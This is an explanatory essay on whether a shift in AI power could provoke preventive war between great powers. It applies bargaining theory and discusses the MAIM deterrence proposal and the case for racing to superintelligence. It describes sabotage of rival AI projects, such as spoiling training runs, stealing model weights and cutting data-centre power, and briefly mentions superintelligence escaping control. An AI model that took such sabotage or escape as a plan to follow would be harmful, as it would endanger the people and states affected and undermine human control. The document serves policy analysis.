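# Great-power war and preventive strikes if advanced AI can be controlled

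## How a shift in power can cause a war that neither side wants

Most writing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence concerns loss of control, in which people build a system more capable than themselves and it pursues aims they never meant to give it. War between states would remain a danger even if engineers solved that problem completely and every AI system did what its owners intended. Governments would still care a great deal about who owned the most powerful systems, and a government that expected a rival to build them first might prefer to fight before the rival finished. Political scientists had explained much of why states might fight in such a situation before the question arose for AI, using a theory that treats war as a failure of bargaining.

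Authors do not all use the terms in this debate in the same way. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the standard at the most competent humans. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on a possible moratorium, defines it by performance in economically relevant domains. *Controllable* AI reliably does what the people or state in charge of it intend, whatever those intentions are. "Aligned" means the same thing here, so an aligned system would help its owner conquer a neighbour if the owner intended that. The *residual risk* is the risk of catastrophe that remains once AI is controllable.

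A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large and lasting enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a similar definition and doubt that such an advantage is possible, because its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. They add that the danger remains even so, because a government might act merely out of fear that a rival could gain such an advantage.

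A *preventive* attack targets a rival that is not about to attack, to stop it from becoming stronger later. An example would be bombing a rival's data centres two years before it finishes its most advanced system. A *preemptive* attack is made in the belief that the rival is about to strike, such as firing at its missile silos because a launch looks imminent.

### Why costly wars are a puzzle

Wars destroy lives and wealth on both sides, and governments know this before they start. Both sides would do better to agree in advance to whatever settlement the war would produce, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) treated why states fight anyway as the central question about war. He illustrated the problem with two players who must divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even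 chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same holds in general. If state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two states cA and cB, then both prefer any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and it exists because war is costly. His result rests on fairly mild assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the states can divide the thing in dispute finely enough. Fearon accepts that leaders are sometimes irrational and sometimes order wars whose costs fall on others, but he asks what could lead two rational governments to fight when a deal they both prefer is available.

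One possible cause is private information. If each player in the $100 example feels sure of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy both. The disagreement is hard to resolve through frank discussion because each side has reasons to exaggerate its strength, and because explaining exactly how it plans to win might make winning harder. AI could make the problem worse. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that current methods of assessing its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same lead and reach opposite conclusions about who would win.

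Another possible explanation for war is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon thought this explanation logically sound but rarely convincing, since states can compensate each other with money, link one dispute to another or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that war over an indivisible prize is a lottery that destroys part of the prize. The two sides could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and destroy nothing, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Powell's argument implies that a winner-take-all contest for superintelligence, as commentators often describe it, would not by itself explain a war. The explanation would have to be that the rivals could not commit to keeping an agreement.

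### The promise a rising state cannot make

A *commitment problem*, in the form that matters most here, is a rising state's inability to promise credibly that it will not use its strength later. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the scholars' blog Political Violence at a Glance, the rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its future position, and the declining state would like to accept, because both would prefer this to war. But both know that the guarantee will be worth nothing once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

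In Fearon's account, war can break out even when neither state is greedy, both understand each other's motives perfectly, and they agree about who is stronger. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, when it must negotiate with a rival it can no longer resist, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. With AI, the rising state is the leading state (the one closer to the most capable systems), and the declining state is its strongest rival, the trailing state. Expecting to lose one dispute after another over territory or trade would be enough to alarm the trailing state's government, even if it didn't expect an army of machines at its border.

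Ordinary penalties may do little to stop a state from breaking a promise once it has become much more powerful, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A fine or forfeited deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, and foreign disapproval matters less to a country that no longer needs foreign cooperation.

### When the declining state attacks

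Powell turned this reasoning into a condition that can be checked with arithmetic. Let the total value in dispute, now and in the future, be 1. The rising state would win a war today with probability p1 and a war after the shift with probability p2. A later war would do damage cR to the rising state, and a war now would do damage cD to the declining state, both measured as shares of the total value. The number d, a little below 1, is the weight the states give to the next period relative to this one.

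If the declining state attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − p1 and bears war costs of cD, so its expected payoff is 1 − p1 − cD.

If the declining state waits, the rising state can try to buy it off. The most the rising state can offer now is everything in the current period, which is worth 1 − d of the total. After the shift, the rising state can expect p2 − cR from fighting, so it can't credibly promise to accept less. That leaves the declining state with at most 1 − (p2 − cR) from then on, discounted by d, so the most it can get in total by waiting is 1 − d(p2 − cR).

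The declining state therefore attacks when 1 − p1 − cD is larger than 1 − d(p2 − cR), which simplifies to:

**d(p2 − cR) > p1 + cD**

The declining state attacks when what the rising state could win by force later, discounted to today, exceeds the rising state's chance of winning now plus the declining state's cost of fighting now. Powell states the condition more generally, with a total value of 1 to divide in each period and any payoff that a state can secure by force. His version reduces to this one when costs are shares of the total. He also interprets the condition to mean that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save.

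### Three cases

In this example, two states start evenly matched (p1 = 0.5), and the rising state expects near-certain victory after the shift (p2 = 0.95), with d = 0.95. These figures and the costs used with them are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example is meant to show which quantities change the outcome.

| Case | cD | cR | d(p2 − cR) | p1 + cD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
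| War is cheap for both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 | War |
| Both keep nuclear forces that survive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.90 | A peaceful deal exists |
| The rising state will be able to disarm its rival | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9025 | 0.90 | War, just |

When war does little damage, attacking now is worth 0.40 to the declining state. It would prefer to wait only if it could keep about 37 percent of the value after the shift. The rising state can credibly promise to leave it at most 15 percent, so no deal can make waiting better than attacking.

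By contrast, the two states have plenty of room for agreement when both have a *secure second strike*, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate even after a surprise attack. An attack now is worth only 0.10, so the declining state would settle for a little over 5 percent after the shift. The rising state also badly wants to avoid a later war, so it can credibly leave its rival as much as 45 percent.

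Now suppose AI will let the rising state carry out a *disarming first strike*, one that destroys or disables the rival's nuclear forces so that it cannot retaliate. A war today still costs the declining state 0.4. A later war would cost the rising state nothing, which is roughly what a decisive strategic advantage would mean in these terms. The declining state still needs a little over 5 percent, but the rising state can credibly leave it exactly 5 percent, so war follows, though only narrowly. A 1 percent chance that the declining state's forces would survive and inflict the old cost of 0.4 would be enough to make a deal possible again.

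The AI lead is the same size in all three cases. If war would do little harm to either side, a much smaller rise, from 0.5 to 0.74, would be enough to cause an attack. If both nuclear forces are secure, even a rise to certain victory would not meet the condition (0.57 against 0.90). Whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than how far ahead the leading state gets. Powell's own simplified version, in which war destroys the same fraction of the value whoever wins, supports the same conclusion. For states that care almost as much about the future as the present, a rise of 0.45 meets his condition only if fighting would destroy less than about 31 percent of the value. If fighting would destroy more than half, even a rise from certain defeat to certain victory does not meet it.

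War is still possible in the case of surviving nuclear forces, however, because the inequality assumes the best terms that the declining state could credibly hope for. War follows whenever the inequality holds, but even when it fails and a peaceful deal exists, the rising state may not offer that deal. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising state makes every demand, and the same figures still lead to war. After the shift, the declining state would have a 5 percent chance of winning a war that costs it 0.4, so it would give in to any demand, and the rising state could take everything. The declining state would keep only what it holds in the current period, worth 0.05, whereas attacking at once would give it 0.10. Fearon notes that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later instead of yielding, its bargaining power would not collapse,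 and it would have no reason to attack now.

Whether a declining state attacks also depends a good deal on how its government weighs nuclear war against what it stands to lose. With these figures, a state that put the damage from fighting now above 0.45 would wait under either version of the model, even if it expected to lose everything afterwards. But Fearon measures that damage relative to the stakes, so the same devastation counts for less when the alternative is the end of the state. Patell and Guest think that a government in that position could consider the risk of nuclear escalation worth taking. It is hard to predict which governments would.

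### Speed, first strikes and concessions

The shift also has to come quickly. In the example where war does little damage, if the rise from 0.5 to 0.95 came in five equal steps, the condition would fail at every step, because the states could adjust their bargain each time. People who study war worry about AI partly because it might shift power all at once. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors and superintelligence arrives before other states can adapt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, treats superintelligence as a way to accelerate all later military innovation, so a lead in superintelligence would bring leads in other military technologies.

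Preemptive war has the same structure. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Powell recognized that holding fire itself shifts power, because a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Suppose that a state has a 60 percent chance of victory if it strikes first and a 40 percent chance if it waits to be struck. On Powell's formula, patient states then fight whenever war would destroy less than a sixth of the value of what is in dispute. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. He thinks they more often narrow the range of possible deals, which makes other bargaining problems worse. A government that already had a preventive motive for attacking would gain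 a preemptive one if it came to believe in a crisis that its deterrent was vulnerable.

Concessions can shift power too. Territory such as a mountain pass is a source of military strength, so a state that gives it up today may have to give up more tomorrow. Powell finds that small concessions of this kind do not lead to war as long as each one changes the military balance only slightly, but a concession that causes a large shift can. An agreement about AI could also shift power. A state that agreed to stop its own project while its rival kept going would give up future bargaining power along with the technology. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, if doing so spares it an attack.

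Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that the existing theory explained why such wars begin but did not properly explain how they end. In the simple model, the winner takes everything for good. But if a raid set an AI project back by only a year, the declining state would face the same choice again once the rival had rebuilt. The value of an attack therefore depends on how long it holds the rival back, which the inequality leaves out.

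### Four views of the danger

People who accept most of this logic still disagree about what to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage, under a regime it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would disable any project that came close to dominance. Others think somebody will build superintelligence whatever happens, and that the safest course is for the United States and its allies to build it first. Rendall and colleagues reply that racing makes war more likely, because it can unsettle the balance of power and frighten the side that is falling behind. Those who favour restraint, reassurance and resilience want the leading state to show, through steps that require sacrifice and can be checked, that it would not use its advantage to threaten a rival's survival. Patell and Guest think this option is worth weighing against the others, but do not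 claim it is the best.

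## The view that the threat of sabotage will keep rivals in check

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to work without a rising state's promises, which the state cannot make believable. If rivals can break the leading state's AI project at any point before completion, they don't have to trust its intentions, and they have a less drastic option than war. *Superintelligence Strategy* set out the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

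They were arguing against three other plans. The first was a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had suggested to Congress in November 2024. The three authors object that satellites would easily spot such a project and that China would not wait for American orders. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks added that the race had become too close for either country to count on a large lead. The second plan was a voluntary pause once AI systems showed dangerous abilities such as hacking. The three authors dismiss this because armed forces want exactly those abilities, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. The third was a hands-off plan, whose supporters would put no restrictions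 on AI developers, sell chips to anyone who can pay, and keep releasing advanced American models openly, because they believe that AI favours defenders. The three authors consider this neither credible nor coherent as a national security strategy.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that a small lead in AI could become a large one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term *intelligence recursion* for AI research and development that runs with no human researchers in the loop. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use the same point to answer critics who note that the United States and China are only months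 apart. They argue that a lead of a few months matters little at today's pace but could matter enormously if the leader started a recursion first.

Such a lead would turn into military power. Hendrycks's examples in the interview are a working missile defence, and AI that makes the oceans transparent and lets a state find its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers. Either would weaken the rival's secure second strike. The numerical example in the previous section showed how quickly a peaceful bargain can disappear once the rising state expects it can disarm its rival.

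The argument's central step is a dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* states most plainly. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and can then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project even if they don't know which will happen.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. They expect powerful states to treat a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.

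The rivals also have the means to act. The most advanced AI depends on enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat, on chips from a fragile supply chain, and on companies whose security Hendrycks and Khoja call remarkably lax. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could still strike during construction, and hackers and disloyal insiders could get in afterwards. Critics question whether rivals could detect a project in time and stop it for long.

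If all this is right, a government that thinks ahead will not bid for dominance, because it will expect the attempt to be very expensive and rivals to sabotage it before it succeeds. The three authors say this requires no treaty, only that states recognise their situation.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from IAPS on artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives a shorter version of the argument with three premises. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that China will therefore act against the American project, and the third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war. The third premise adds a reason for restraint to the original argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where the leading state holds back mainly because its project would fail.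 Here it holds back because persisting could lead to a great war. A leader who thought the project could survive a few attacks would not be deterred by the prospect of failure, but might still fear the war.

Some governments might press on despite the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would still be useful. Such a government would have to spend money on protection that it would rather spend on research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if rivals made their threats conditional on those methods. If it ignored every warning and refused all inspection, its rivals would at least know what kind of state they were dealing with. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect this to happen, because they doubt that a state would seek dominance whatever the consequences if it foresaw how its rivals would respond.

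### What is forecast and what is advice

IAPS separates two claims that readers have often confused. *Descriptive MAIM* is a forecast that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. *Normative MAIM* is the judgement that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to increase their capabilities slowly and together while the threat of sabotage remains, and that people who want a good outcome should try to bring this about. A person could accept either claim and reject the other. For example, someone might think sabotage very likely but dread it.

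*Superintelligence Strategy* defends both, but it isn't consistent about when the forecast applies. It states in a heading that MAIM "is the default regime", but in its answers to common questions it describes a dynamic that "may soon exist". *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Time op-ed that presented the paper to the public, expected MAIM to become the default as nations recognized the possibility. Hendrycks was more candid in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, where he said he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China was already talking in these terms. The forecast is therefore best read as a conditional claim that leaders will turn to sabotage once they believe superintelligence is near and would be decisive. If they never come to believe this, or believe it too late, the deterrent will not exist when it is needed.

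The paper also denies that it advocates attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compares itself to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence, which studied the threat of nuclear war without recommending it. That defense is partly fair, but the op-ed urges the United States to make clear that any rival project aimed at superintelligence "will provoke retaliation", and to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. This is a policy of threatening attacks and preparing for them, even if the hope is never to carry them out.

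Hendrycks and Khoja best explain how MAIM's description of the situation fits with its advice. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates the temptation to sabotage, whether or not anyone has heard of MAIM. In their view, poor intelligence about a rival's progress, sudden breakthroughs and premature attacks are dangers of the race itself, and critics wrongly blame MAIM for problems it is meant to address. The advice consists of measures to make otherwise unplanned attacks more orderly.

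### The escalation ladder

The main tool for this is an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts by severity that both sides understand in advance. Nuclear strategists drew up similar rankings during the Cold War so that neither side would mistake a limited step for the start of an all-out attack. The example in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five levels.

| Level | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
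| Espionage | Spy on developers' communications, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoil training runs, make chips fail more often, or steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) |
| Overt sabotage | Launch visible cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, or delete code |
| Kinetic attack | Physically destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them |
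| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to be able to stop low on this ladder. Their model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Covert sabotage of AI may also go unnoticed, because training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, and the victim may put a disappointing result down to bad luck. In the paper they judge physical attacks on data centres likely to be unnecessary, and in the interview Hendrycks called them "pretty needless", since disabling the power supply would be enough.

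The paper also recommends that each side's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the advantages of secrecy. A government that blames a failed training run on a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't depend on identifying the culprit, because a general risk of sabotage is enough to make the project a bad investment. That holds only if governments know the risk is high, so somebody has to make the threat openly even if the attacks stay hidden.

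The highest level of the ladder is close to the war the strategy is meant to avoid. A state that threatens its rival's other assets after espionage and hacking have failed to stop a project is back in the position of a declining power deciding whether to fight. The ladder lowers the risk of war to the extent that the lower levels succeed.

### Keeping the standoff stable

States would need some shared idea of what provokes an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as the activity most worth deterring. They reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term is too vague to shape anyone's expectations. But they do not think a threshold has to be exact. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows precisely where that line lies, and no rival seems willing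 to test it. They also say that most projections put a recursion at months to years, rather than the days or weeks that critics fear, and that inspections could support earlier thresholds.

During the nuclear era, the superpowers deliberately placed missile silos and command centres far from large populations. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends the same for large data centres. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the reasoning also applies to power plants, since an attack on one that also serves a city would do much more harm, and anger the victim far more, than an attack on one that serves only a data centre.

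Transparency would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. AI systems could eventually serve as inspectors, examining a rival's code on site and reporting only whether the facility was keeping to the rules, whereas a human inspector could hardly avoid learning secrets. The paper also suggests that rivals might one day hold joint off-switches. It argues that the threat of sabotage would make states willing to accept such arrangements, because they would prefer inspection to sabotage.

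The most surprising recommendation in *Superintelligence Strategy* is to leave data centres and AI secrets vulnerable to rival superpowers. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers limited their defences against each other's missiles, because a well-defended side might have been tempted to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a similar understanding that states will not fortify their data centres, and warns that even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. It also advises AI companies to protect their secrets from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not to try to keep out a superpower. Security that strong could take years to achieve and would drive away much of the workforce (a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals). It would also make rivals more nervous. A government that followed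 this advice would have to accept that its strongest rival could steal its best systems, which few governments would find easy to defend at home.

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary measure, which they hope can hold off a destabilising bid for some years, until states have a more verifiable arrangement. In the original paper's scenario, AI would meanwhile make countries richer and ease relations between them. They could then run a slow recursion under joint supervision and agree beforehand on how to share the benefits.

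### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence works on governments that have something to lose, so the second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and reckless regimes. States would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, guard the weights of the most dangerous models, and require safeguards in systems open to the public. These measures support MAIM directly, because people whom no threat would restrain could use a large stock of smuggled chips to run a destabilising project.

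The remaining part of the strategy is competitiveness. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips on which Western AI depends, and a Chinese invasion would hurt the West's AI development far more than China's. The paper warns that this could give China a decisive lead, so it calls for chip factories in the West. It also calls for secure supplies of drones. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he did not expect companies to stop racing voluntarily. He wanted the rivalry to move into chips, robotics and drones, where being behind is bearable. But chips are also the main ingredient of superintelligence, so a country that competes hard in making them gets closer to being able to build what the strategy forbids. The strategy relies on the thresholds to stop that country from going ahead.

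### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the condition in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. In both cases, each side remains vulnerable to the other and knows it. Under MAD, however, both sides already have the weapons and threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act before a rival has the capability.

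MAD depends on forces that can absorb a surprise attack and still strike back, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects remaining easy to damage. MAIM stops working once a project is safe from interference or has already produced a system powerful enough to defend itself. A nuclear deterrent succeeds when nobody ever uses it, but a MAIM regime could be working as intended while sabotage was going on. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which have involved repeated action over many years.

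They call this preemption. In political science, most of it would usually be called preventive, because a state that is training an AI system is not about to attack anyone. They would dispute that label, because they regard the pursuit of total dominance as itself coercive and sabotage as self-defence. They say norms will shift as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

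### What remains if AI is controllable

The dilemma at the centre of the argument is that a rival might either lose control of its AI, endangering everybody, or use it to dominate. Controllable AI removes the first danger, but the second is enough for the argument to work. None of IAPS's three premises concerns accidents. In the Time scenario, China nears superintelligence first, and American security is under threat whether or not Beijing can control what it is building.

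*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a diagram of where an American superintelligence project might lead. Every path on which control fails ends in human extinction. If we assume that control succeeds, the remaining paths end in one country crushing the other or in a severe escalation between them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would consider that a very large assumption, since they think a recursion at full speed would likely lead to loss of control.

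However, the risk of losing control also gives the leading state its own reason to go slowly, because an escaped superintelligence would threaten the country that built it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even its allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion, because they too would suffer if control failed. If AI is controllable, the leading state loses that reason for caution. Its allies might be glad to see it win, and the trailing state would have fewer partners in demanding a halt.

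The rival's motive for sabotage would also depend more on what it believes about the leading state. While accidents are possible, a rival has reason to sabotage even a leader it trusts completely, because good intentions do not prevent accidents. Once AI is controllable, the rival's reasons for sabotage are that it expects the leading state to gain overwhelming power and suspects it will abuse that power.

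## The view that the safest course is to build it first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for building superintelligence first in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published online in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the United States and its democratic allies should build it well before China does, guard their secrets closely, and offer China terms once the outcome is beyond doubt. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published nine months later, instead advises the United States to leave its data centres exposed and its AI secrets within a rival superpower's reach.

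Aschenbrenner doesn't think American restraint would stop China from building superintelligence, so he compares an American lead with a Chinese victory or a neck-and-neck race, both of which he considers far more dangerous.

### How a short lead could become a decisive one

Aschenbrenner's model is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

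Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would equal the gap in the Gulf War. But a lead of two months would be worth less than two years of ordinary progress, so this arithmetic does not support his claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive. That claim relies on a fast intelligence explosion, in which a few months separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. The more advanced systems might then cripple older armed forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so extending the analogy to China requires the further and much-contested claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power.

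In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up. It could already make chips that seemed only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has. The West's main advantage was its algorithms, which he thought might soon be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But American companies guarded their algorithms so poorly that he expected China to steal them. The Slovenian newspaper Delo, in *Nemški genij pri UI izgubil 30 milijard dolarjev*, reports that OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says the reason was a warning about Chinese espionage that he had sent to the board, but OpenAI denies that this was why it dismissed him.

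Aschenbrenner considers defeat intolerable because it might be permanent. Earlier dictators had to fear coups and revolts, since they depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders. Obedient robots, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection would remove that fear. He admits he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He also says he doesn't know which values are right, so he wants to preserve political systems that can correct their mistakes. But he thinks anybody who held such power would find it very hard not to use it, and that applies to Washington too. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he relies on a government chain of command, the courts, Congress and allied partners to restrain an American project.

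### What a two-year lead would buy

Aschenbrenner thinks that with only a two-month lead, the United States would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months at a critical point or divert much of its computing power to safety research. This argument is about losing control of AI, so it matters much less if AI can be controlled. He also fears that in a tight race both sides would keep producing weapons that upset deterrence, and that countries such as North Korea could use stolen systems to design biological weapons. A country with a longer lead could build defences first and stop the most dangerous technology from spreading.

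A lead would also provide leverage in negotiations. Aschenbrenner dismisses an early treaty because of *breakout*, in which a state secretly starts a crash programme and wins before the others can respond. Under the arms control agreements of the 1980s, the superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons each, so secretly building some more would have gained them little, whereas cheating on an AI treaty could win the whole race if a few months' lead is decisive. He would therefore negotiate only after the lead was secure. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, also calls a treaty a non-starter. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he points out that the Senate would have to ratify it and that nobody yet has the technology to verify a Chinese halt. He still expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI accident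 that kills many people.

### When the trailing state can see the lead

Aschenbrenner argues that a large enough lead would end the contest, because once China's leaders knew they couldn't win, their only option would be to negotiate. He would make them an offer at that point, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. But a government that knows it is about to lose for good also has the strongest reason to attack while an attack could still work.

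He recognises this, and predicts that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". He explains in a note that rivals will have limited time to disable the leader's computing clusters before the leader acquires, for example, an impenetrable missile defence. He lists protecting data centres from outright attack among the government project's tasks.

Under Powell's condition, a lead that only promises future strength makes an attack more likely. To discourage one, the lead must also raise the leader's chance of winning a war *today*. In the earlier example where war would do little harm to either side, that chance would have to rise from 50 percent to about 71 percent before the rival could prefer to wait. In the example where the leader will later be able to disarm its rival, 51 percent would be enough. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the danger is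 greatest after the lead becomes visible and before it has produced usable weapons or well-defended data centres.

On Aschenbrenner's 2024 timetable, that period could last for years. He expected the government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028, superintelligence to arrive by 2030, and the existing American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. A project that merged the leading AI companies and built a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be hard to miss.

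Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind racing and ask when a rival would still hold back. They find only three cases. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would be unlikely to be racing. The project might stay secret, which they think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rival might believe it could still win, which requires the close race that Aschenbrenner most wants to avoid.

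A close race is also dangerous, because each side has a reason to strike before the other pulls ahead, and the hope of winning restrains a government only while that hope lasts. But a lead that has not yet become military power may be worse, because the trailing side loses hope of winning while it can still attack. Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead is safer is convincing for the period after the leader can protect itself, but much less convincing for the years before.

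### Terms for the loser

Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, China would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation in exchange for guaranteed non-interference in its affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In *IV. The Project* he describes a similar offer to other countries, including non-democracies. They would give up their own superintelligence projects, and the American-led coalition would promise never to use superintelligence offensively against them. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

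The economic part of the offer might be believable because the country offering it could become rich enough to make its rival far wealthier at little cost to itself. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, an economy would be nearly 14 times larger after a decade, and a tenth of its output would exceed everything it produces today.

The security guarantee is harder to believe, because it is the promise that a rising state cannot credibly make, and Aschenbrenner would offer it when China had the least power to hold the United States to it. He also wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, so non-interference would not extend to a Chinese superintelligence project. Other Americans have described their aims in ways that would worry Beijing more. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company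 Anthropic, who has called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Nuclear history only partly supports this view. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it failed to stop the Soviet Union from building them. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had nuclear weapons, including China. Aschenbrenner's offer would put China in roughly the position that the treaty gave to states without nuclear weapons.

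A coalition might make the guarantee somewhat more credible if several governments had to approve any attack. Aschenbrenner's model for this is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States agreed not to use nuclear weapons against others without each other's consent. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, an international project would constrain any single country more than a purely American one would, and would make a formal agreement on sharing benefits more likely. It might also have a larger lead because its members would pool their resources. But the Chinese government might doubt that a British or Japanese veto would protect it much.

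### Kreps's case for speed and openness

The political scientist Sarah Kreps also defends faster progress, but not for the sake of an American victory as such. She argues that the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or what they mean to do with it. Her argument appears in the second chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House.

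Kreps starts with the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. The problem gets worse when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Progress in AI is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters, and commercial developers may not share their governments' aims. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

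Quicker progress would shorten this period, and Kreps thinks AGI could then help prevent wars. She imagines governments and companies running separate systems that simulate a crisis, with common rules for testing them and presenting the results. Before imposing a blockade, for instance, a government could examine how its rival was likely to interpret the move. Even partial agreement between the rivals' forecasts would give their diplomats a starting point for talks.

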